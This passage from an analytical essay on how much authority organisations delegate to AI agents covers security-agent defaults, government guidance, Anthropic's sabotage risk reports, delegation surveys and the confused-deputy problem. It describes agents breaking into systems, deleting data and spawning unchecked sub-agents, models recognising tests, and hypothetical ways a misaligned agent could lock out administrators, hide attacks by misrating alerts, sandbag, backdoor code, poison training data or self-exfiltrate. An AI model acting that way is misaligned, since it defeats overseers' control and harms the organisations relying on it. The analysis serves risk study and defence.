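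Market trends may weaken this separation. CISA and its partners note that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and they expect more sophisticated devices with AI for "engineering and modifying control". An operator could acquire AI with write access just by replacing an old controller. The agencies advise operators to insist on contracts that let them switch such features off. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may forget how to run equipment manually, which would make switching the AI off harder. Regular manual drills would help a lot with this problem, which is a milder version of Sabien's point about hospitals that can't give up their AI.

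*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which CISA and five other agencies published in May 2026, covers office and cloud systems as well as industrial sites. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. It also recommends that a person approve actions where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, and that the organization, not the agent, decide which actions those are.

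In one of the agencies' examples, an agent installs security updates and can write to files across the company's devices. An insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both, because its permissions allow it, and destroys evidence that investigators might need. The agencies recommend preventing agents from writing to logs and having a person review any request to delete them. These safeguards would work equally well against an agent trying to hide its own actions.

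Taken literally, "low-risk tasks only" would rule out agents that disable accounts or repair production servers on their own. But in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still said that agentic AI could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders", and recommended starting with lower-risk uses and expanding from there. The two positions are compatible if the restriction is temporary, and the May guidance does recommend increasing agents' access in stages. That makes the timing of each stage important, but the agencies don't give a test for when to move to the next one. Organizations also aren't required to follow any of this advice.

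### The defaults side by side

| Authority level at the start | System | Access at the start | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | AWS DevOps Agent | Read-only | Grant it further permissions |
| Recommend | CrowdStrike Charlotte AI | Whatever its user is allowed to see | Let agents respond, with or without approval |
| Act after approval | Azure SRE Agent | Reader or Privileged, as the customer chooses | Switch it to Autonomous mode |
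| Act after approval | AI in industrial control, if operators follow CISA's advice | Data sent out of the plant, with no permanent way in | Anything, since the advice is voluntary |
| Act without approval | Microsoft Defender's attack disruption, which isn't a language-model agent | LocalSystem on domain controllers | Exclude particular accounts and devices |

The system with the most authority can take only a few kinds of action, while the language-model agents, which can do a much wider range of things, all start with less authority. This arrangement is reasonable and supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organizations will make AI prove itself before giving it more authority. But an administrator can give each of these agents more authority by changing some settings.

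It therefore matters who can change those settings. The agencies' May guidance says that agents shouldn't be able to modify their own privileges. This is easy to get wrong in a cloud, where the agent is one of the customer's resources. If a customer gives Azure SRE Agent privileged access to a group of resources that includes the agent, the agent might be able to loosen its own restrictions. Customers should keep the agent's settings where the agent can't change them.

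### The case for speed

The best argument for letting defensive software act alone is that attackers can move faster than people. CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first foothold and their move to another machine. The fastest criminal breakout it recorded in 2025 took 27 seconds, so an analyst who needs ten minutes to read an alert would be too late to stop it. Typical breakouts are slower, but even a slower attacker can succeed against a hospital that has nobody on duty at 3 a.m.

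Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) describes a ransomware attack on a manufacturer. Microsoft's Defender software detected the attackers copying credentials from many machines and contained the account they were using. Microsoft says automatic disruption helped contain the attack, so speed was useful. But the attackers later obtained the credentials of a domain administrator, the most valuable account on the network, possibly through machines that Defender didn't cover.

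Automatic responses can also do harm when they are wrong. Microsoft claims at least 99% precision for automatic containment, meaning that at most one containment in 100 hits something harmless. Suppose that waiting for a person would let each real attack do an extra $100,000 of damage. If 99 of 100 containments were correct, acting at once would prevent $9.9 million of damage, so waiting would be better only if the one mistake cost more than that. Isolating the wrong laptop costs far less. Isolating a computer that controls a furnace or a patient's ventilator might injure someone, which is a good reason to treat such machines differently.

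CrowdStrike's figure for its triage agent, over 98%, is almost as high, but it measures how often the agent's verdicts match those of CrowdStrike's human experts. Suppose a SOC gets 10,000 alerts, ten of them from real attacks, and the agent judges 98% of each kind correctly. It will probably catch all ten attacks, but it will also flag about 200 harmless events. If the SOC let it isolate every machine it flagged, about 95% of the isolated machines would not be under attack. The agent's real errors may well be distributed differently, and by default CrowdStrike doesn't let it isolate anything. Still, a customer should ask how often the agent is right when it recommends action, rather than overall.

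In deciding whether to let software act alone, reversibility matters at least as much as accuracy. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that staff can release a contained machine or re-enable an account, and Microsoft is previewing a form of isolation that expires after a set time. Letting software act alone is much easier to justify when the action ends by itself. The same reasoning counts against letting it delete data or open a valve, since nobody can undo a flood. A mistake in security software can also affect many organizations at once, as in 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world.

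### Locking out the administrators

An agent that can lock out an attacker can also lock out the administrators, because both actions use the same permission. The agent would only have to label the administrators as attackers, whether by mistake or deliberately.

Outsiders may be able to misuse the authority of automated security software without controlling the software. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training and research organization, that under certain conditions an attacker could turn Microsoft's automatic defenses against the customer. According to the summary on daily.dev, a researcher imitated the signs of a serious attack, and Defender disabled every account in the network's directory, including the domain administrators'. The researcher used Defender as a confused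 deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority, to do something that would normally require an administrator's rights.

This also shows a limit of the 99% figure. Microsoft measured precision on real customers' data, where few people were trying to provoke a false alarm. An attacker who deliberately creates the kind of case the software gets wrong can make it fail every time. According to the same summary, Microsoft responded that customers should keep attack disruption on and adjust it for each group of devices. That is probably right for most of them, since criminals attack companies every day and this trick is new.

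Staff can undo an automatic action only if they can still log in. Organizations can prepare by keeping an emergency administrator account that the automatic system isn't allowed to act on. Defender permits such exclusions, though Microsoft discourages them because automatic containment won't stop an attacker who steals an excluded account. The risk seems clearly worth taking for one account, if its password is kept in a safe and an alarm sounds whenever anybody uses it.

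A misaligned agent with the right to disable accounts wouldn't need to fake an attack to lock out the administrators. It could do so directly, as the AI does in the infrastructure scenario from Stix and colleagues. The emergency account would also help here, provided the agent couldn't disable it or read its password. But the lockout would be obvious within minutes, and people with physical access to the servers could respond without logging in.

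Triage agents pose a subtler danger because they decide which alerts people see. If a security operations center automatically closes every alert that its triage agent rates as harmless, a hostile agent can hide an attack by rating the resulting alerts as harmless. It doesn't need permission to change any other system, and the false ratings look like the thousands that agents get wrong by accident.

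The May guidance recommends several independent monitoring systems that check each other, which would help if they didn't all rely on the same model. People can also recheck a random sample of the closed alerts. If an attack sets off 20 alerts and the agent closes them all, checking 1% of closed alerts gives an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. Checking 10% raises the chance to 88%. For a SOC with 10,000 alerts, a 10% sample is about 1,000 alerts, and reading them would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

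## How much access agents hold inside AI companies

Companies that develop AI also run agents on their own systems. Those systems hold the weights of the newest models, the pipelines that train the next ones and large amounts of computing power, so access to them matters more for a takeover than access almost anywhere else. An agent that tampers with training data could change how a later model behaves for everyone who uses it, which would affect far more people than deleting a car rental company's bookings.

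AI companies also use their new models internally. According to the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), staff used Claude Opus 4.6 in research, model training, security and safeguards, both with and without a human operator. By mid-July they also had an unreleased system called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that they used it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work.

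### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, so an outsider might well get different results.

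Agents that write most of the code don't necessarily decide what goes into production, since that depends on how carefully people review each change. Agents that lead research presumably make more choices than those that write code on request, although Anthropic says people still supervise the research.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people remained in control of the research and mostly used the models as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR attributed most of the speedup to AI.

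In an informal Slack poll, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Progress hasn't sped up nearly that much, so either they overestimated, which is easy to do in such a poll, or much of their extra output makes little difference to the next model.

These numbers don't show how many agents can read model weights or start a training run, and they cover only one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of rogue deployments, meaning AI that runs without its developer's authorization, at Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

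### Eight ways to misuse a job

Anthropic's February report describes a threat it calls sabotage, in which a model with powerful access inside an organization uses that access to tamper with the organization's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The model might pursue dangerous goals persistently, pursue them only in some situations, or make an innocent mistake where the stakes are high.

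Anthropic's priority among sabotage risks is sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by about half or more, such as from 2% to 3%. Such sabotage could therefore do enormous harm even if nobody noticed anything at the time.

The likelihood of sabotage depends heavily on how people use the models. Anthropic considers sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people are heavily involved in reviewing their work. It considers sabotage highly plausible if models routinely do significant technical work with very little oversight, as a senior employee might, though the likelihood would then depend on the models' goals and how well the company monitors them.

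Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a model could do this kind of harm. Most wouldn't require the model to break into anything.

| Pathway | What the model would do | Would it need to hack? |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Do slightly worse work than it could, across many projects | No |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Spoil a particular project | No, if it works on that project |
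| Code backdoors | Leave hidden flaws for a later misaligned model to use | No break-in, but it needs the skill to hide a flaw from reviewers |
| Poisoning training data | Shape what a later model learns | No, if its job is to produce the data |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy its own weights out and run elsewhere | Almost certainly, unless its job includes handling the weights |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep running inside the company without oversight | Probably, though an agent that manages computing jobs has a head start |
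| Sabotage at other AI developers | Undermine research at a company that uses it | No, if that company gives it the work |
| Sabotage of government decisions | Distort the advice or analysis that officials receive | No, if officials rely on it |

As with agents that manage employees' accounts, narrower permissions give little protection against the six pathways that need no break-in, because the agents need the access to do their job. The company can still have people or other software check the agents' work.

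Self-exfiltration and rogue deployment are easier to guard against, since few jobs require access to the weights. They are also the only two that would give an AI the persistence Karnofsky's scenario requires. The other six might help a later model or spoil the research meant to catch it, but the company could still switch off the current model as easily as before.

In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic judges that its models are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside customers' use than through its own. Although Anthropic has many customers, this conclusion makes sense given what its internal systems contain.

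### From "very low" to "low"

Karnofsky has also worked on this problem at Anthropic, where he co-wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report rated the risk as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's rating in February 2026 was almost identical. When it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic still called the overall risk very low, but higher than for previous models, and said it would have to improve its safeguards faster to keep risks low. In August it raised the rating to "low".

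SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. In July, the company had disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security tests. It later found a fourth, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents on a failure of operational security and on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

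The risk depends on what models are inclined to do as well as on what they can reach. The break-ins were evidence about those inclinations, so they raised the rating even though the threat mostly requires no hacking. Anthropic had also become more concerned that models might exploit permissions they find in their environment, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that the company had already seen Opus 4.6 aggressively acquire authentication tokens during internal pilot use.

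Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of "very low". The ratings are words rather than probabilities, so it is hard to say how much the risk rose.

The company's case for "low" depends mainly on detection. It argues that its models probably can't hide harmful plans from its oversight, so the company would probably have noticed severe misalignment by now. It also expects that a misaligned model would have to try several times to do serious harm, which would give monitoring several chances to catch it.

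If monitoring catches 40% of harmful actions, it has a 92% chance of catching a model that needs to take five of them, but only a 40% chance of catching one that needs to take a single action. The 92% figure depends on the five chances being independent, and they would be far from independent if all five actions took place somewhere the company wasn't monitoring.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges its models may recognize tests more often, and understand more about how the company oversees them, than researchers believe. Either would make good behavior under observation weaker evidence of how the models behave elsewhere.

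### Agents that nobody was monitoring

The August report also contains a case in which monitoring was missing. ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the report from a cybersecurity perspective, describes it under the heading "The Agent That Deleted the Jobs". An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither the company's logging nor its automated monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks.

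This looks like the same kind of accident as the database deletions at smaller companies, and it isn't evidence that the agents had aims of their own. But no agent had to break in to reach those resources. Anthropic writes 186-page reports about this danger, so if it can leave such a gap, other organizations probably have larger ones.

Monitoring can also fail where it exists. According to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring to test it and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. Anthropic withheld details of specific weaknesses from the public report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. This is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders can't judge how serious the remaining weaknesses are.

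### What METR could check

METR has reviewed the August report's sections on misalignment and on automated research, starting with misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi says the reviewers questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

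Reviewers who have only the company's own report can find flaws in its reasoning, but they can't check whether monitoring covers as much of the company's work as the report claims. The cluster episode gives reason to doubt that claim.

METR had much better access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let METR interview its researchers. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

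In August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress, though it was less confident of this than before. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has now crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low.

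In October, METR had seen little but could publish everything it wrote. In November it had seen much more and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment.

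The reviews also arrived late. By November 5, nearly four months after the report's cutoff date, Anthropic had finished training two more models. METR's agreement that the risk was low applies only to the earlier models.

### What each view can claim

Sabien's argument is better supported here than in security operations. In little more than a year, Anthropic went from writing almost all of its code by hand to having Claude write most of it, without any model having to seize anything. It did this while publishing detailed accounts of how such a model might act against it, so awareness of the danger evidently doesn't prevent people from handing over the work.

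Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that companies can delegate work to agents without giving them control. Anthropic still reviews code changes, runs some agents in sandboxes and protects its model weights separately, and METR found that people were in charge of the research. Ordinary logging would have exposed the agents on the cluster. But these limits protect the weights much better than they protect the next model from bad work by the current one. Permissions can stop an agent from reading a restricted file, but they can't stop it from doing poor safety research.

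The eight pathways fit the middle view best. A model could influence its successor through the work its developer assigns, but it would probably have to defeat the developer's security to run somewhere else. Even sabotage through assigned work takes some skill, because a flaw in the code has to survive review and a pattern of poor work has to look accidental. Anthropic's "low" rating depends on current models being bad at this, so the risk could rise as models improve even if the company grants them no new permissions.

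## How fast organizations are delegating authority to agents

Few organizations describe their agents' work in as much detail as Anthropic does, so most of the evidence about other organizations comes from surveys. Reports on these surveys often conflate four quantities: how many organizations use agents, how many agents hold credentials, what those credentials reach, and how often a person approves an action. One can rise while another falls. If a hospital replaces one agent that can change any patient's record with 50 that can only read the appointment calendar, it uses more agents but has delegated less authority.

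McKinsey's yearly survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), has the best figures on how many organizations use agents. The best figures on the other three quantities come from 1Password and JumpCloud, two companies that sell access-management products. Atwell (2026) describes 1Password's survey in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*. JumpCloud's findings appear in its *New Study* (2026) and in Channel Insider's *JumpCloud Report Finds AI Agent Security Gaps Widening*.

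| Quantity | Best figure | Who answered, and when | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations using agents | 40% of those with revenue above $1 billion are scaling agents, and 22% of smaller ones | 1,719 people at all levels, May–June 2026 | Consulting |
| Agents holding credentials | An average of 15.8 per organization interact with internal systems | JumpCloud's survey, published May 2026 | Access management |
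| What the credentials reach | 71% of respondents say agents can reach sensitive data | 1,000 IT, security and development staff at US firms with at least 250 employees, May–June 2026 | Access management |
| Human approval | 25% of organizations require human review before high-risk actions | 800 IT leaders in the UK and US, published July 2026 | Access management |

1Password sells access management products, so it benefits when customers worry about access. SecurityBrief US, for example, cites one of 1Password's findings in its coverage of a new 1Password product for privileged access. This commercial interest may affect which questions the company asks and which results it publicizes, though it doesn't make the answers false.

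### More users and an unknown number of credentials

Large companies are adopting agents quickly. The share scaling them rose from 27% to 40% in a year, according to Tinkoff and colleagues, while the share of smaller organizations doing so stayed flat. But a company counts as scaling agents even if it does so in only one department, such as marketing, where the agents may have no access to servers. In IT, the department most likely to be scaling agents, the figure is only 12%.

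Adoption figures also depend on what a survey asks. *AI Agents at Work 2026*, from Okta, another company that sells identity management, cites the company's previous survey, in which 91% of organizations already used agents. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that only 15% of 501 US business leaders said their companies had coordinated groups of agents working at scale. Both figures could be right, since a company can say it uses agents even if only one employee is trying one out.

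Nobody has a good count of the credentials that agents hold. Companies often count "non-human identities", which include the service accounts and API keys that programs used long before agents existed. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* reports 109 machine identities for every human one, but we can infer almost nothing about agents from that ratio. In 1Password's survey, a third of IT and security staff had no idea how many agents or non-human identities their company was using.

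Developers are ahead of most employees in adopting agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that 46% of the developers in 1Password's survey run agents in production. That share is high, and developers are the people most likely to have privileged credentials, but an agent in production might only answer customers' questions.

### What the credentials reach

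The 71% of respondents who said their companies' agents can reach sensitive data were referring to data such as customer information, intellectual property and personnel files. Access to personnel files can let an agent seriously harm the people in them, but it doesn't let the agent shut down a server. None of these surveys estimates how many agents can change production systems or create accounts, abilities that would matter much more for a takeover.

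JumpCloud (2026) reported in May that 66% of organizations gave agents at least as much system access as human employees. However, an agent that runs under an employee's own account automatically has the same access as that employee, so the figure may partly reflect how people install agents. More worryingly, JumpCloud says that 38% of agents in business-critical environments get significantly more access than their human counterparts.

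At 41% of the organizations in 1Password's survey, agents also reach data that nobody meant them to have. Agents there can reach roughly twice as much as their organizations have approved, so counting only approved access would considerably understate the total.

In the same survey, 40% of developers give agents standing access. The share of agents that have it may differ, since a developer who once forgot to cancel a token may count the same as one who never cancels any. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, an article by a JumpCloud manager, describes how standing access often begins. A team borrows an existing account or key to try out an agent, the trial goes well, and the agent moves into production with the same credentials still active. The team then grants it broader permissions for later tasks. Few organizations would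 notice soon, because only 34% regularly replace or audit such credentials, according to Sophos' *The State of Identity Security*.

### How often a person approves

JumpCloud's July figures show the sharpest change. In six months, the share of organizations requiring human review before high-risk actions fell from 40% to 25%, while the share letting agents take them without human review rose from 11% to 26%. In a post on the company's blog, *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI*, Krishna (2026) defines high-risk actions as those taken directly inside critical databases, production environments and communication platforms. She adds that 44% of organizations now rely on automated review after the fact, which can reveal a bad change to a database but can't prevent it.

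With 800 respondents, a 15-point fall is far too large to be chance, provided the earlier survey was of similar size, but it may partly reflect differences in who answered. JumpCloud's other figures move too fast to be believable as changes in the same organizations. The share with more non-human identities than employees rose from 53% in May to 83% ten weeks later, while the share with agents in production apparently fell from 72% to somewhat over 60%. The current level of oversight has better support than the trend, because the May report also found that 24% of organizations let agents take high-risk actions with no human supervision.

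Security teams seem more cautious. In a survey by Darktrace, which sells security products, 70% of security professionals said AI in their operations center needed human approval to act, and only 14% let it take some actions alone. Among executives, the latter figure was 18%, so they may overestimate how much autonomy agents have.

Even where a company requires people to approve an agent's actions, they may do so without much scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This leaves a serious gap, because an agent that reads a password or deletes a file may leave no trace in the code. The developers weren't a representative sample, but the survey compared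 two habits of the same people, so the difference is harder to attribute to who was sampled.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers against treating repeated approval as a sign that users want the action, since users may be approving out of fatigue. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

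Okoone's *AI agents now handle one-third of IT actions* reports that human approval of AI-proposed actions rose from 23% to 41% in three months at 40 companies. This means that people said yes more often, not that oversight increased.

### What usage records show

Usage records avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 used it in more than 40%.

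This is probably partly because trust grows with experience. But the sample included only people who had signed up since September 19, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been keener on automation from the start. Following the same people over time would help separate the two explanations.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks these users have switched from approving each step to watching and intervening. That can work well when an agent goes wrong gradually, but not when the harm happens too fast for anyone to step in, as when the PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds.

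Between October 2025 and January 2026, the turn length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, and then declined somewhat. The median barely changed from about 45 seconds. Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth across model releases, and concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, delegation could grow quickly even if models stopped improving. But a long turn is only weak evidence of authority, because an agent can work for hours in a sandbox without being able to affect anything outside it.

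Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls made by agents that customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single action that an agent takes through other software.

| Type of action | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| From agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| With some apparent human involvement | 73% |
| Apparently irreversible | 0.8% |

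These numbers are more reassuring than JumpCloud's, but they cover all tool calls, most of which are harmless, while JumpCloud asked about high-risk actions. On the most complex tasks, human involvement fell to 67%. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic found that it sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none, so the real shares with human involvement are probably lower. Irreversible actions can also add up even at 0.8% of calls. An agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would take eight such actions a day. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

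Software may still check actions that are approved automatically. The programmer Simon Willison discusses an "auto mode" in which software makes the decision instead of the user. He thinks this is better than asking people to click OK every few steps, but notes that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

### Forecasts, past and open

In August 2025, Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. Elsewhere in the announcement, it wrote "up to 40%", a much weaker claim that 10% would satisfy. Gartner also complained that people often call simple assistants agents, so the measured share depends heavily on what counts as an agent.

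The surveys can't show whether the forecast was correct, because they count organizations rather than applications. The share of large companies scaling agents did reach 40% in 2026, but its match with the forecast is a coincidence. Even if the forecast was correct, that would show only that software companies had added agents to their products. Customers might leave the agents switched off or give them nothing important to do.

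Other forecasts are still open.

| Forecast | Due | Would it show that agents have more authority? |
|---|---|---|
| A third of agent deployments will combine agents with different skills (Gartner) | 2027 | Not by itself |
| An average Global Fortune 500 company will use over 150,000 agents (Gartner (2026)) | 2028 | Only if many hold privileged access |
| AI agents will run most of a company's processes with little or no human involvement (61% of leaders in Deloitte's survey expect this, according to News Anyway) | 2030 | Yes |

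Gartner's forecast of 150,000 agents per company by 2028 starts from fewer than 15 in 2025. That is at least a 10,000-fold increase in three years, or a doubling about every 12 weeks. The expected growth in Palo Alto Networks' survey is much lower, at 85% in 2026. If that rate continued, 15 agents in 2025 would become about 95 by 2028. Gartner might still be right if it counts every small agent that an employee sets up. Many of those would have little access, though some would inherit their creator's permissions.

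The 2030 forecast is the most relevant to authority, but executives' expectations are a poor guide. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, some respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the next year. A year later, only about half as many reported that it had. Only 16% of the leaders in Deloitte's survey say their processes are ready now for the autonomy in the 2030 forecast. Trust is also low. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, reported by Fortune (2025), 6% fully trusted agents to run core processes. The survey's sponsors, Workato and AWS, sell automation and cloud services, so they had little reason to want a low figure.

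### What could slow delegation

About 20% of McKinsey's respondents say operating costs have constrained their use of AI, and the share reporting any effect on profits has stayed at 37%. According to IT-Online's *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (2026), only 17% of chief information officers have rules for abandoning low-value AI projects already in production. An agent that isn't worth its cost may therefore keep running and keep its credentials. Tight budgets could also weaken oversight, since a company can save money by cutting the time people spend on approvals.

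Distrust does more to slow delegation. In Deloitte's survey, 70% of leaders named the inability to trust and govern agents as a barrier to wider use. Better safeguards would remove this barrier. More than half of the responses to Wu and colleagues' question about granting more autonomy called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. JumpCloud, which sells a product for unifying IT systems, found that organizations with unified systems were nearly five times as likely as average to use agents in business-critical work. Better controls may therefore make each grant of access safer while increasing the number of grants. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably welcome that, since they want agents to work freely within firm limits. Sabien would see it as one more way for AI to spread into everything.

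PocketOS's hosting company and AWS both tightened their rules after accidents, but awareness of problems alone doesn't make developers more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The most likely explanation is that heavy users both hear about more problems and click through more requests. Jason Meller of 1Password told Help Net Security that companies usually deploy agents first and write a real policy only after an incident.

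Insurers and auditors could act before an incident. An insurer could charge more for a company whose agents have standing access to production, much as it might for a building without sprinklers, and an auditor could refuse to approve accounts that an unsupervised agent can alter. Both would need records that many companies don't keep. Krishna cites an estimate that only 52% of organizations track or audit the data their agents access. The ITPro article adds that by the time an auditor asks about an agent, the business may depend on it. Withdrawing the agent's access would then disrupt the business, as Sabien argues on a larger scale with hospitals.

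Regulators could make human approval mandatory. Anthropic argues against requiring it for every action, saying this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in avoiding friction, but the evidence that people approve actions without paying attention supports its argument. A rule requiring credentials to expire after each task would be easier to check and wouldn't depend on anyone's attention.

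AI companies' pauses in 2026 affect deployment less directly. A pause in training or a delayed release postpones a more capable model, but it doesn't revoke the access customers have already given to older ones. Meanwhile, companies feel pressure to move faster. In November, Gartner (2026) reported that AI-driven competitive displacement had entered the top five emerging risks in its survey. Most of the constraints on delegation seem likely to slow the adoption of new agents more than they reduce the access of agents already in use.

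### Measuring authority

Researchers could measure growth in agents' authority by surveying the same organizations every six months with the same questions. They should ask how many agents can change production systems, create accounts or grant permissions, and how many can do so without approval. They should report numbers as well as percentages, because the percentage can fall while the number of agents able to do serious damage rises. For example, if five of a company's 10 agents can change production systems, and a year later 20 of its 100 agents can, the share has fallen from 50% to 20% but the number has quadrupled.

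Cloud companies could answer some of these questions without a survey. Microsoft, for example, could publish the share of customers who give its Azure SRE Agent privileged access and the share who switch it to Autonomous mode. These figures would be more accurate than survey answers, because administrators often don't know what their agents can access.

*Scanning the Harness* (2026) describes a search of 3,171 public code repositories for risky configurations of coding agents. Repeating it each year could show whether developers were loosening restrictions on their agents. But the search over-represents projects that advertise or distribute agent tools, and private companies' settings could be quite different. Researchers would also need records from running systems, because a configuration file can't show whether the agent ever received a working credential.

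JumpCloud's May report found that 55% of organizations had no central way to cancel all of their agents' access. The most useful figure might be how long a company takes to do this in a drill.

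## How limited permissions combine across agents and tools

An auditor who checks each agent's permissions separately can badly underestimate what the agent could do, because one program can often get another to act for it. Security engineers ran into this problem long before language models existed.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Around 1977, a company called Tymshare rented out time on its computers. Customers could use its compiler, a program that translates code people write into code a machine can run. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells the "nearly true story" of how a customer used the compiler to destroy Tymshare's billing records.

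The compiler wrote to two files. One held statistics about how people used the programming language. Tymshare kept it in a directory called SYSX and let the compiler write to any file there. The other held debugging notes, and the customer chose its name. Tymshare also kept its billing records in SYSX. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the name for the debugging file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing file because the compiler had permission to change it, even though the customer didn't.

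The operating system correctly identified the compiler and found that it had permission, so a better identity check wouldn't have helped. The system couldn't determine whether the compiler was using its own authority or the customer's. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted on authority from two sources and had no way to keep them separate.

The obvious repairs don't work well. Blocking the compiler from putting any debugging notes in SYSX would stop people who had good reasons to put them there. Blocking it only from writing to the billing file would mean that programmers had to update the compiler whenever somebody added another sensitive file. Tymshare let programs switch between two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

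Hardy prefers capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and carry the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging notes. A customer with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for it, so the trick would fail without anyone having to list the files that need protection.

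Companies can easily recreate Tymshare's problem with an AI agent. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an assistant that serves a company's developers and uses company-wide credentials. A developer who isn't allowed to read a project's code can ask the assistant to fetch it. The code store checks the assistant's identity, which has access, and returns the code.

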